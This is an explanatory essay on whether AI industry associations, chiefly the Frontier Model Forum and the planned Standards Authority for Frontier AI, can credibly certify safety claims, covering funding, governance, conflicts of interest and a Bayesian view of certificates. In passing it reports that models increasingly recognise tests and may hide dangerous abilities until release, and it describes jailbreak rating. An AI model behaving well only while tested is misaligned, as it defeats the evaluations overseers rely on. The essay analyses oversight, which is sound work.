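# Industry associations as certifiers of AI safety claims

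## Industry associations, safety claims and what a certificate can tell you

An industry association is a body that the companies of one industry fund and govern, wholly or mainly, to look after their shared interests. Several associations in artificial intelligence (AI) now work on safety. They publish advice on how to test models and answer government consultations. A few grade models or plan to approve the auditors who will. A developer makes a safety claim when it releases a model and states that it has tested the risks and finds them acceptable. The practical question for buyers, insurers, legislators and the public is whether an association's approval adds a great deal to that claim or almost nothing.

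### What developers claim, and why outsiders struggle to check it

The claims that matter most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The Frontier Model Forum, the US non-profit association of leading AI developers, needs a working definition to decide who may join. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same one-year lag but also includes the software that developers build around a model.

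A safety evaluation tests what harm a model can do, or how it behaves when people misuse it or when it acts on its own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes one common type, in which testers look for abilities that could help somebody build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. They might ask the model about the laboratory steps where a novice would get stuck, or give it a hacking exercise. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too.

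Developers publish some of the results in a safety report, usually called a system card or model card. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will manage risks as models improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. These documents have become more detailed, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who makes decisions.

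Safety reports are hard for outsiders to check. Much of the relevant detail is confidential, some of it for good reason, because a full account of how a model might help a weapon-maker would itself help weapon-makers. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, so they could send prompts and read answers. They could not test a version without safeguards, which would help them learn the worst case, and they could not tell whether the developer had softened or left out a bad result. Developers also keep changing their products after the tests, so a finding can be out of date within weeks. Some claims are too vague for anyone to verify.

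Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release. This difficulty affects insiders as well, so better access alone would not solve it.

### Five acts that pass for approval

Press coverage tends to conflate five things an organization can do about a safety claim: commenting, endorsing, standardizing, certifying and accrediting. They differ mainly in whether anyone has written down beforehand what would count as failure.

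Commenting means giving an opinion on someone else's draft or claim, and it commits nobody to anything. The Frontier Model Forum's list of publications includes a September 2025 comment on an outline for a testing standard, drafted by NIST, the US government's standards institute.

An association that endorses a safety claim goes further by publicly approving it, but still without a defined test. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members "share a desire to get it right on safety". This is a mild case, because the Forum was vouching for the companies' intentions and not for any particular model, but it is hard to say what finding would have stopped the Forum from writing it. Membership can also work as an implicit endorsement. According to a 2024 version of its *Membership* page, the Forum asked applicants for evidence of review processes that could delay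 or suspend a release. That is a real condition, though the page gave no pass mark.

Standardizing means writing a shared specification of what to test or do, and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a May 2025 brief on a common biosafety threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for more assessment or stronger safeguards. This brief hardly counts as a standard yet. Three months later, the Forum acknowledged in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that prescribed standards for outside assessment did not yet exist.

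A certificate is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a model or company meets a standard. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holds a certificate from the audit firm Schellman under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews a company uses to run its AI work. The certificate covers how the company manages itself, but does not cover any model. A company could in principle meet every clause of the standard and still release a dangerous model.

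An accreditation body attests that a certifier is competent. In March 2026 the British certifier BSI (2026) announced that it had accreditation from American, British and Dutch boards to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027, would play a role similar to an accreditation body's by certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

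StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* sets out a scheme in which a manufacturer may test its own product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party may certify or accredit. A third party here has no interest in the deal between seller and buyer. An association of sellers fits that description badly because, although it is not the seller, sellers fund it.

### Who does the assessing

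The same test result deserves different weight depending on who produced it. A developer's own staff know the most, because they have the model's internals, the unreleased versions and the records of what went wrong in training. But they also work for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

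An association is less tied to any single launch than the developer is, and it can compare practice across its members. It also has a motive for strictness that an individual developer lacks, because one disaster can hurt every firm in a sector. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, after which consumers' distrust spread across companies. A sensible association would therefore want to restrain its most careless member. The central uncertainty about such bodies is whether that motive outweighs the wish to keep the member and its fees.

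Outside firms and non-profits make up another group, and the usual label for their work, "third-party assessment", hides a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum divides it into three jobs:

- confirmation, in which outsiders re-run the developer's tests or review its methods and reasoning;
- robustness, in which they apply methods of their own, including attempts to break the safeguards;
- supplementation, in which they lend the developer expertise or extra hands for its internal testing.

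Supplementation is closer to contracting than to checking, and the Forum largely concedes this. Outside testers credited in a safety report could have done any of the three kinds of work, and some reports do not name the testers. Testers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialized non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff dedicated to this work.

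Governments also test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute have examined some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Public testers don't depend on developers' fees, but they need developers' cooperation where no law compels access, and most governments find it hard to hire and keep the necessary experts. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision, roughly as in finance. The argument is reasonable, but several of them work at organizations that would plausibly carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

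### Conflicts of interest

That last point is an example of a conflict of interest, which means that a person's money, career or reputation depends on the verdict they give. Someone with a conflict of interest can still be honest, but they may decide doubtful cases in their own favor.

Fees are the most obvious way a certifier can depend on the firms it assesses. Member firms fund the Frontier Model Forum, which asked each of them to commit for at least three years, according to its membership page. Paid auditors have a similar problem. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators, forbids payment that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract or early access to the next model. In financial auditing, a client is often considered a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual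 fees. An auditor with clients of equal size would need at least seven to stay under 15%. There are not many more frontier developers than that, so an auditor that worked only for them would struggle to stay under the limit.

Representatives of the member companies make up the Forum's operating board, so if staff wanted to publish something damaging about a member, a board that includes that member could overrule them.

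Staff seconded from a member company bring expertise that an association could not easily hire, but they have a conflict of interest because they expect to return to that company. Equity creates a similar conflict, and many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies they would be assessing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They concede that exceptions may be necessary because there are so few experts.

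An association that lobbies for its members has a reason to stay quiet about findings that would strengthen the case for regulation. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues, which may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. It does send agencies its views on draft guidance, which is narrower than lobbying but can still shape the rules its members will face.

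Fees push a certifier towards leniency, but the hope of keeping rivals out pushes it towards harshness, at least against outsiders. Established companies might write tests that they pass easily and that a small or open-source developer cannot afford. If they did, a reader would have grounds to doubt some failures as well as some passes. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the SAFA plan, reports that some people in the industry fear that tests will be used this way.

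### How much a pass should change your mind

Credibility, in the sense that matters here, is how much a body's approval should change a well-informed reader's estimate of a model's risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ [P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, and that two certifiers each pass 95% of safe models. The lenient certifier also passes 90% of unsafe models, while the strict one passes 20%.

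- After a pass from the lenient certifier, the remaining risk is 0.90 × 0.20 ÷ (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.18 ÷ 0.94, or about 19.1%.
- After a pass from the strict certifier, it is 0.20 × 0.20 ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80, or 5%.

The lenient certificate moves the estimate by less than one percentage point and the strict one cuts it by three quarters, although the two might look identical on a website. Both certifiers pass safe models at the same rate, so the difference comes from how often they pass unsafe ones.

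A reader who cannot tell whether a certifier is lenient or strict, and considers each equally likely, should put the chance that a certified model is unsafe at about 12.6%. Pass rates are of limited help in telling the two apart, because a high rate can result from lenient certification or from mostly safe models. In this example, the lenient certifier passes 94% of all models and the strict one 80%, but the strict one would also pass 94% if only about 1.3% of models were unsafe.

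Corruption can produce the 90% figure, but an honest certifier would also arrive at it if its test did not measure the danger, or if the model recognized the test and behaved well while it lasted. A certificate for a management system may be similarly weak evidence about a model, since the auditor did not set out to examine the model. A certifier therefore needs more than independence from developers to be credible.

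The starting figure also depends on who applies. If a lax scheme attracts the developers with the most to hide, the risk among its applicants might be 30% instead of 20%. A pass from the lenient certifier would then lower it only to about 29%, so a certified model would deserve more suspicion than the average one.

### The bodies and the evidence

The table adds four organizations to those already introduced. MLCommons is an engineering consortium that grades models on its own safety benchmark. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC. CAISI and CAICT are not industry associations, but they test models alongside the associations.

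| Body | Money and staff | Who governs it | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (US) | Fees from member firms | Board of member representatives | Comments, endorses, works towards standards |
| SAFA (US, planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up | Not settled; no government oversight planned | Would standardize and accredit auditors |
| MLCommons (US-based) | Member organizations | Board drawn largely from members | Standardizes; grades models, which comes close to certifying |
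| AIIA (China) | CAICT leads much of the work | Members, with government guidance | Standardizes; publishes members' safety pledges |
| CAICT (China) | State institute | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Standardizes, tests, certifies |
| JTC 21 (EU) | National standards bodies; employers pay for their experts' time | Delegations from national standards bodies | Standardizes |
| CAISI (US) | Federal budget | Commerce Department | Tests models, writes guidance |

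Evidence on how often these bodies would pass an unsafe model has to be indirect, because measuring that rate would require knowing which models really were unsafe. Charters, membership rules and publications show who pays and what each body has done so far. Researchers have compared scores on industry-built tests with other measures of a model's risk, which helps show whether the tests are valid, and incident records can be compared with what companies promised. Industry certification has existed long enough in older sectors to produce some results, though these may be imperfect guides to AI. Experiments have tested how changing who pays an auditor affects the verdicts, and how people respond to a seal. Economists have worked out when a certifier that depends on its clients' fees would still find it worthwhile to fail one of them.

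## The record of the Frontier Model Forum and US trade associations

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members two years later, when the executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named them in *The AI Security Landscape*, his June testimony to a House subcommittee.

### Members, money and control

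Most of the Frontier Model Forum's admission criteria concern documents and intentions. According to an older membership page, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publicly acknowledge that they pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support outside research and evaluation, and attend the Forum's workshops.

It is hard to tell how strict the Frontier Model Forum's membership requirements are. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member has published a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth". Elon Musk's xAI has also published a framework but is not a member. The Forum's documents do not say whether xAI applied or name any rejected applicant.

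Each member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director. The six directors listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* are all company executives, and at least four have policy, public affairs or global affairs in their job titles. People in such jobs normally explain their company to governments. None of the six has a title that suggests running safety tests, though Microsoft's director comes closest as the company's chief responsible AI officer.

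The Forum's tax return for its first year, July 2023 to June 2024, republished on the website Siviq, lists four of the five voting directors as independent. Under the tax definition, independence depends mainly on whether the organization pays a director or does business with them. The founding companies' executives on the board therefore count as independent of the Forum, while its salaried executive director presumably does not. Nearly the opposite test would be more useful for judging a certifier, because the main concern is directors' ties to the companies whose claims it certifies. The return also reports a conflict-of-interest policy with yearly disclosures, but no whistleblower policy or audited accounts, though the Forum may have added these since.

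Dues came to $2 million in that first year, and the Forum spent about half. Legal fees and advertising made up more than a third of the spending, which is not unusual for a new organization. The annual report shows revenue rising to $3 million. These totals would fit equal dues of $500,000 per company, first from four members and then from six, although the Forum does not publish individual contributions. If that guess is right, losing one member would cut revenue by a sixth, which is above even the 15% mark from financial auditing.

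The budget would also limit the Forum if its directors wanted a stricter body. Meserole started in October 2023, and the first employee followed in March 2024. The annual report does not include a headcount, but $3 million a year would not pay for a large team of people who can test frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders once planned for some outside influence. The Forum's *Our purpose* page, published at launch, promised an advisory board "over the coming months", and a later page still described one in the future tense. The Forum's current governance text no longer mentions it. An advisory board could not have overruled the directors, but it might have objected in public.

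### What the Forum publishes

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports, a research update on nuclear security, five comments to federal bodies and Meserole's testimony. The briefs define terms, classify methods and describe what members do. The field is still at an early stage, and eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles.

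Some of this work is useful. A March 2025 brief on biological testing sorts information into what developers should publish, what they should show only to trusted experts and what they should keep private. An outsider who finds a system card short on detail could use those tiers to ask whether the company withheld information for security or for convenience. Common testing methods would also help buyers, because two developers can currently each report that a model stayed below the danger threshold while using different tests and thresholds.

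The Frontier Model Forum's newest product comes closest to something a certifier could use. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. An assessor scores how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily somebody could discover it. The scores combine into a tier. The Forum says it will check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. It is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

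If the scale holds up, it would be useful because an outside researcher could find a jailbreak in a member's model, rate it by the members' own method and publish the result. But the scale rates individual jailbreaks, not the overall safety of a model. A model with one severe known jailbreak might still be safer than a model that nobody has tried hard to break.

### Could a member fail?

The August 2025 report on third-party assessments shows that the Frontier Model Forum's members know a lot about such assessments but have committed themselves to little. Much of its advice is good. Outsiders who re-run a developer's tests should concentrate on surprising results and on scores close to a danger threshold. Reviewers of a biological test should check whether it measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. They should also look out for developers who treat a lack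 of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum, though an association of developers, frankly acknowledges that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves the harmful abilities within reach.

The report is much vaguer about what a developer has to do. The table compares the report's answers with hypothetical rules specific enough for a member to break.

| Question | What the report provides | A rule that a member could break |
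|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders assess the model? | They can, "where appropriate" | Yes, for every model near a danger threshold |
| Who may do it? | For open-ended tests, even the developer's own staff, if "sufficiently independent" | Nobody whom the developer employs |
| What access do they get? | A version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" | A version without safeguards, for at least four weeks |
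| When do they work? | When testing is "most likely to produce meaningful test signals" | Early enough to finish before release |
| What follows from a bad result? | No duty to publish it or to delay the release | The assessor publishes it, and the release waits for a fix |

One developer could give three outside groups a month with a model without safeguards and publish everything they find. Another could have a separate team of its own employees review its internal tests and publish nothing. Both would be acting consistently with the report, so no member could fail to comply with it.

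The Forum openly presents the report as a description of current practice, but such a description cannot show that current practice is good enough. The report also doesn't identify which companies follow which practices. The Forum says its companion report on capability assessments offers "a field-wide perspective" and does not describe any single company's methods, so careful and careless members can both cite it.

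### Warnings between competitors

The Forum may be most useful where outsiders see least of it. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, such as attempts to get unauthorized access to a model;
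- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Competitors have reasons to share information about vulnerabilities through the Forum. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and publishing it would help attackers before the other company could respond. Companies that exchange information in private also have to worry about antitrust law. The Forum provides the legal arrangements and a secure channel, which a university or consumer group would struggle to offer.

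The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had shared information about vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum also plans a trial with developers outside its membership. It gives no counts and no example of a company fixing a flaw because a competitor had warned it. One such example, with a date, would strengthen the Forum's case more than several further briefs.

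The confidentiality that makes the exchange possible would also make the Forum an awkward certifier. Companies will admit embarrassing flaws only if they trust that nobody will use the admission against them. If the Forum also graded models, it would have to either ignore what companies had told it in confidence or use that information, in which case they would probably tell it less in future.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing channel does not replace a duty to report accidents. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company typically must inform an authority within a set time after something goes wrong. A member could use the channel faithfully without any regulator or customer hearing about the problem.

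### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also helps pay for tests that others can run. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative that started in late 2023, gets its money from the four founding companies and from philanthropic donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 projects that the Forum picked from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

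One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by a team at the biosecurity organization SecureBio. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. Another grant went to Nemesys Insights for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. SecureBio's test is available to regulators, academics and companies, so a government could use it on a member's model without asking the Forum to assess the model. These grants are probably the Forum's clearest contribution to outside scrutiny, though the grantees did the work.

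Control of the money has moved closer to the companies, however. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page states that the Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced that it was closing. An older Forum page described the fund as "administered independently". The Forum therefore oversaw the second round, and its directors come from companies that build the models the grantees study. Nothing in the published record suggests that this skewed the choice of projects, but researchers who hope for another grant have some reason to soften their criticism of those companies.

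### Advice to Congress

The Forum reported no more than $2,000 of in-house lobbying expenses on its first-year tax return, which is consistent with its policy against lobbying. Meserole also told the House subcommittee that the testimony would not advocate specific measures.

Its advice nevertheless tended to suit the Forum's members, though that does not make it wrong. It advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels between companies and government, many of them voluntary, because this would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". It asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law, and on when the public may see information that companies volunteer to agencies. It also warned at some length about adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one against the owner's terms. This is a real safety concern because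 the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but distillation also takes business from the Forum's members.

The testimony's main argument was that recent advances in hacking ability had followed a long trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast a score of 87% on a programming benchmark by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93%. This is decent evidence that policymakers should have seen such models coming, but it is not evidence about whether a particular release was safe.

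Meserole cited Anthropic's own system card for Mythos and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Forum presented no measurements of its own, even though Congress had asked about its members' most worrying capabilities.

### What membership tells a reader

No title on the Forum's publication list reports a test of a member's model, a member's failure or a sanction. The Forum's published admission criteria mention no later review of members and no procedure for expelling them. As far as the public record shows, the Forum has never done any of these things.

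The Forum may have done more in private, which public documents would not record. Its staff might have talked a company out of a reckless release, or a competitor's disapproval in a working group might have worked better than a rule. The documents are good evidence of the Forum's powers and how it uses them in public, but poor evidence of how people behave in its meetings. An insider could reasonably think better of the Forum than the documents justify, but outsiders cannot credit it for pressure they cannot see.

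The decision to admit Amazon and Meta in May 2024 also could not contain information about a model that either company trained in 2026. Membership does suggest that a company has published a safety framework and discusses risks with its competitors, which is some evidence in its favor compared with a developer that does neither. But a company would presumably remain a member whether or not its next model was safe, so a reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was unsafe before learning of the membership should stay very close to 20%.

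Critics worry that bodies like the Forum provide reputational cover, because a legislator who hears of the Forum may assume that someone is already checking. How often this happens is hard to measure, but members' statements sometimes claim more than the work supports. When the Forum released its jailbreak scale, Anthropic's head of public affairs called it an example of how industry can "ensure AI is deployed safely and securely". A scale for rating jailbreaks can help companies decide what to fix first, but it does not ensure safe deployment.

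Google, OpenAI and Anthropic apparently see the gap too, since SAFA, the body Stan reports they are planning, would be separate from the Forum.

### The associations that lobby

Companies that want to influence legislation can use other associations. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress lobby for technology companies, and Amazon and Google have supported all three. In 2024 the three associations opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and, later, to hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

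The three associations also objected to a milder successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law does not require any developer to pass a safety test.

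The industry often objected that Congress should set the rules because a patchwork of state laws would be costly to follow. This argument has some merit, since 50 incompatible testing regimes would waste a lot of effort, but it is weaker against a law that mostly requires companies to publish information many of them already publish.

Not all of the Forum's members agreed with the lobbyists. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. The Forum published no comment on either bill, in keeping with its policy. Its board, with one director from each company, would have found it hard to agree on a comment.

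Forum membership also signals less than it did before SB 53. Publishing a safety framework was once a voluntary step that set members apart. The law now requires large frontier developers to publish one, and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that doesn't follow its framework.

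## The plan for an industry-run US standards authority

In the spring of 2026, the idea of a US self-regulator for AI included a federal agency that would have final authority over its rules. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would have no government supervisor.

### How the government dropped out

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who formerly worked at the White House budget office, proposed in April that the government regulate AI through a supervised self-regulatory organization. Such a body writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's oversight. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) notes that Congress has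 used similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

The developers published their own plans in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) came closest to Thomas's idea. It proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with industry backing, a board of independent directors and company representatives, and federal oversight.

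OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposed building up CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and a developer would not have to wait if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

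The idea gained momentum in July, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay in favor of a body like FINRA. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the design. AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States.

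Other technology executives mostly welcomed the essay. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, and OpenAI's called it "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, dates the essay to July 14. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, in which the SEC would supervise the new regulator.

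The administration had a practical reason to consider the plan. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions, but apparently neither side liked working this way.

The federal plan then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 reports that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

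The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began their discussions before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. Almost everything known about SAFA's design comes from that report's unnamed sources.

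### The White House commitment

On September 29, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

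Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

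The third layer goes further than the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, which recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate". But the reported terms do not specify how much access the auditor gets, who counts as independent, or whether a bad report must delay a release. The companies face no penalty for ignoring the agreement, which Trump described as "morally binding". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but sees open questions.

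Zuckerberg and Huang signed, although they had opposed a new regulator. This suggests that they objected more to outside enforcement than to the controls, though signing a voluntary document committed them to little. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. SAFA would do much the same work, and it is unclear how the two efforts fit together.

### What SAFA would keep of FINRA

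Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA and fund it. Its rules bind them with the force of law, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to Thomas, FINRA's board seats 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. The public governors may not have a material business relationship with any member firm, and together they can outvote the industry governors. The SEC has the final say over FINRA's rules, which it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from."

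These features depend on one another. A broker has to pay FINRA even if it disliked its last inspection, so its fees give it little leverage. A company that disliked a SAFA standard could presumably leave and withdraw its funding. If it stayed, no federal agency would be there to tighten a weak SAFA standard.

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Rules undecided; no law compels anyone to join |
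| Money | Industry fees | Three developers are setting it up; no funding terms announced |
| Board | Majority of public governors | No composition announced |
| Supervisor | SEC, which can change the rules | None planned |
| Enforcement | Binding rules and penalties, with appeals | No powers set out |

The comparison with FINRA therefore makes SAFA look stronger than it would be. Current reporting suggests that SAFA would share FINRA's private status and industry backing, the features that worry critics most, but would lack the compulsory membership and government supervision that are meant to make up for them. Even FINRA, which has both, faces complaints that it goes easy on large firms.

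Only Congress could make membership compulsory or give a federal agency power over SAFA's rules. But the founders can give independent governors a majority on the board without legislation, so their choice will be good early evidence of how much independence they want SAFA to have.

### The four reported jobs

李's account of The Information's report gives SAFA four main tasks:

- supporting tests by third parties before a developer releases a model;
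- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specifying how developers should carry out the safety pledges they have already made;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors and audit organizations.

SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should run tests itself.

The work on pledges could fill the largest gap in the Forum's record, its lack of rules specific enough for a member to break. The White House agreement needs the same kind of detail, since its signatories have promised external audits without agreeing on what counts as one.

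Incident rules that required all developers to report the same kinds of event in the same way would let outsiders compare developers' records and let auditors check whether earlier tests had missed a reported problem. But this depends on who receives the reports. Confidential reports to SAFA would give the public little benefit beyond what it gets from the information Forum members already share with one another.

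Qualifying auditors is the task that most directly affects credibility. It would screen out firms that lack the skills, which is valuable when few people know how to test frontier models. But it would also give the founders a second way to influence auditors. An auditor that failed a founder's model might lose its next contract with that company, and its qualification would depend on a body that company had helped set up. SAFA could reduce this problem by letting auditors appeal to people with no tie to a developer, and by publishing its reasons whenever it withdrew a qualification.

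Google's June paper gives some idea of what one founder would want from audits, though it describes a body with federal oversight. At first, an auditor would check once a year whether a company had followed its own safety framework, using "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalized the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, presented these audits as voluntary.

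Some secrecy is reasonable, but an auditor who sees only predefined documents will have trouble discovering what the company left out. If every final report stays confidential, a buyer also cannot tell a company that passed easily from one that barely passed. SAFA could publish a short verdict and a list of unresolved problems without giving attackers anything useful.

### Launch and leadership

The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, they appear not to have publicly announced a launch or a chief executive, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

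According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. For the top posts, the working group had also discussed former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 cautions that the group had not formally approached everyone it discussed, and that some may no longer be under consideration.

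The candidates for science adviser show how hard it is to find an expert without a conflict of interest. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. METR would be an obvious organization for SAFA to qualify, so Barnes might be advising on standards for METR's own work. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know far more about testing than most people without such ties, and SAFA could ask them to stay out of particular decisions. Such ties would be harder to justify if most of SAFA's leadership had them.

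Thomas thinks board members should understand AI but need not be eminent scientists, because technical staff would draft the rules. Board members would also need political judgment and some experience of opposing management, and Thomas considers an activist investor closer to the right profile than a distinguished academic.

### Would the founders control it?

Critics expected an industry-run regulator to favor its members well before SAFA had a name. The technology analyst Carmi Levy, quoted by Kahn, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Members could also get a favorable outcome just by controlling the agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A body that tested only whether AI models help with cyberattacks and weapons could do so honestly and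 still miss other dangers.

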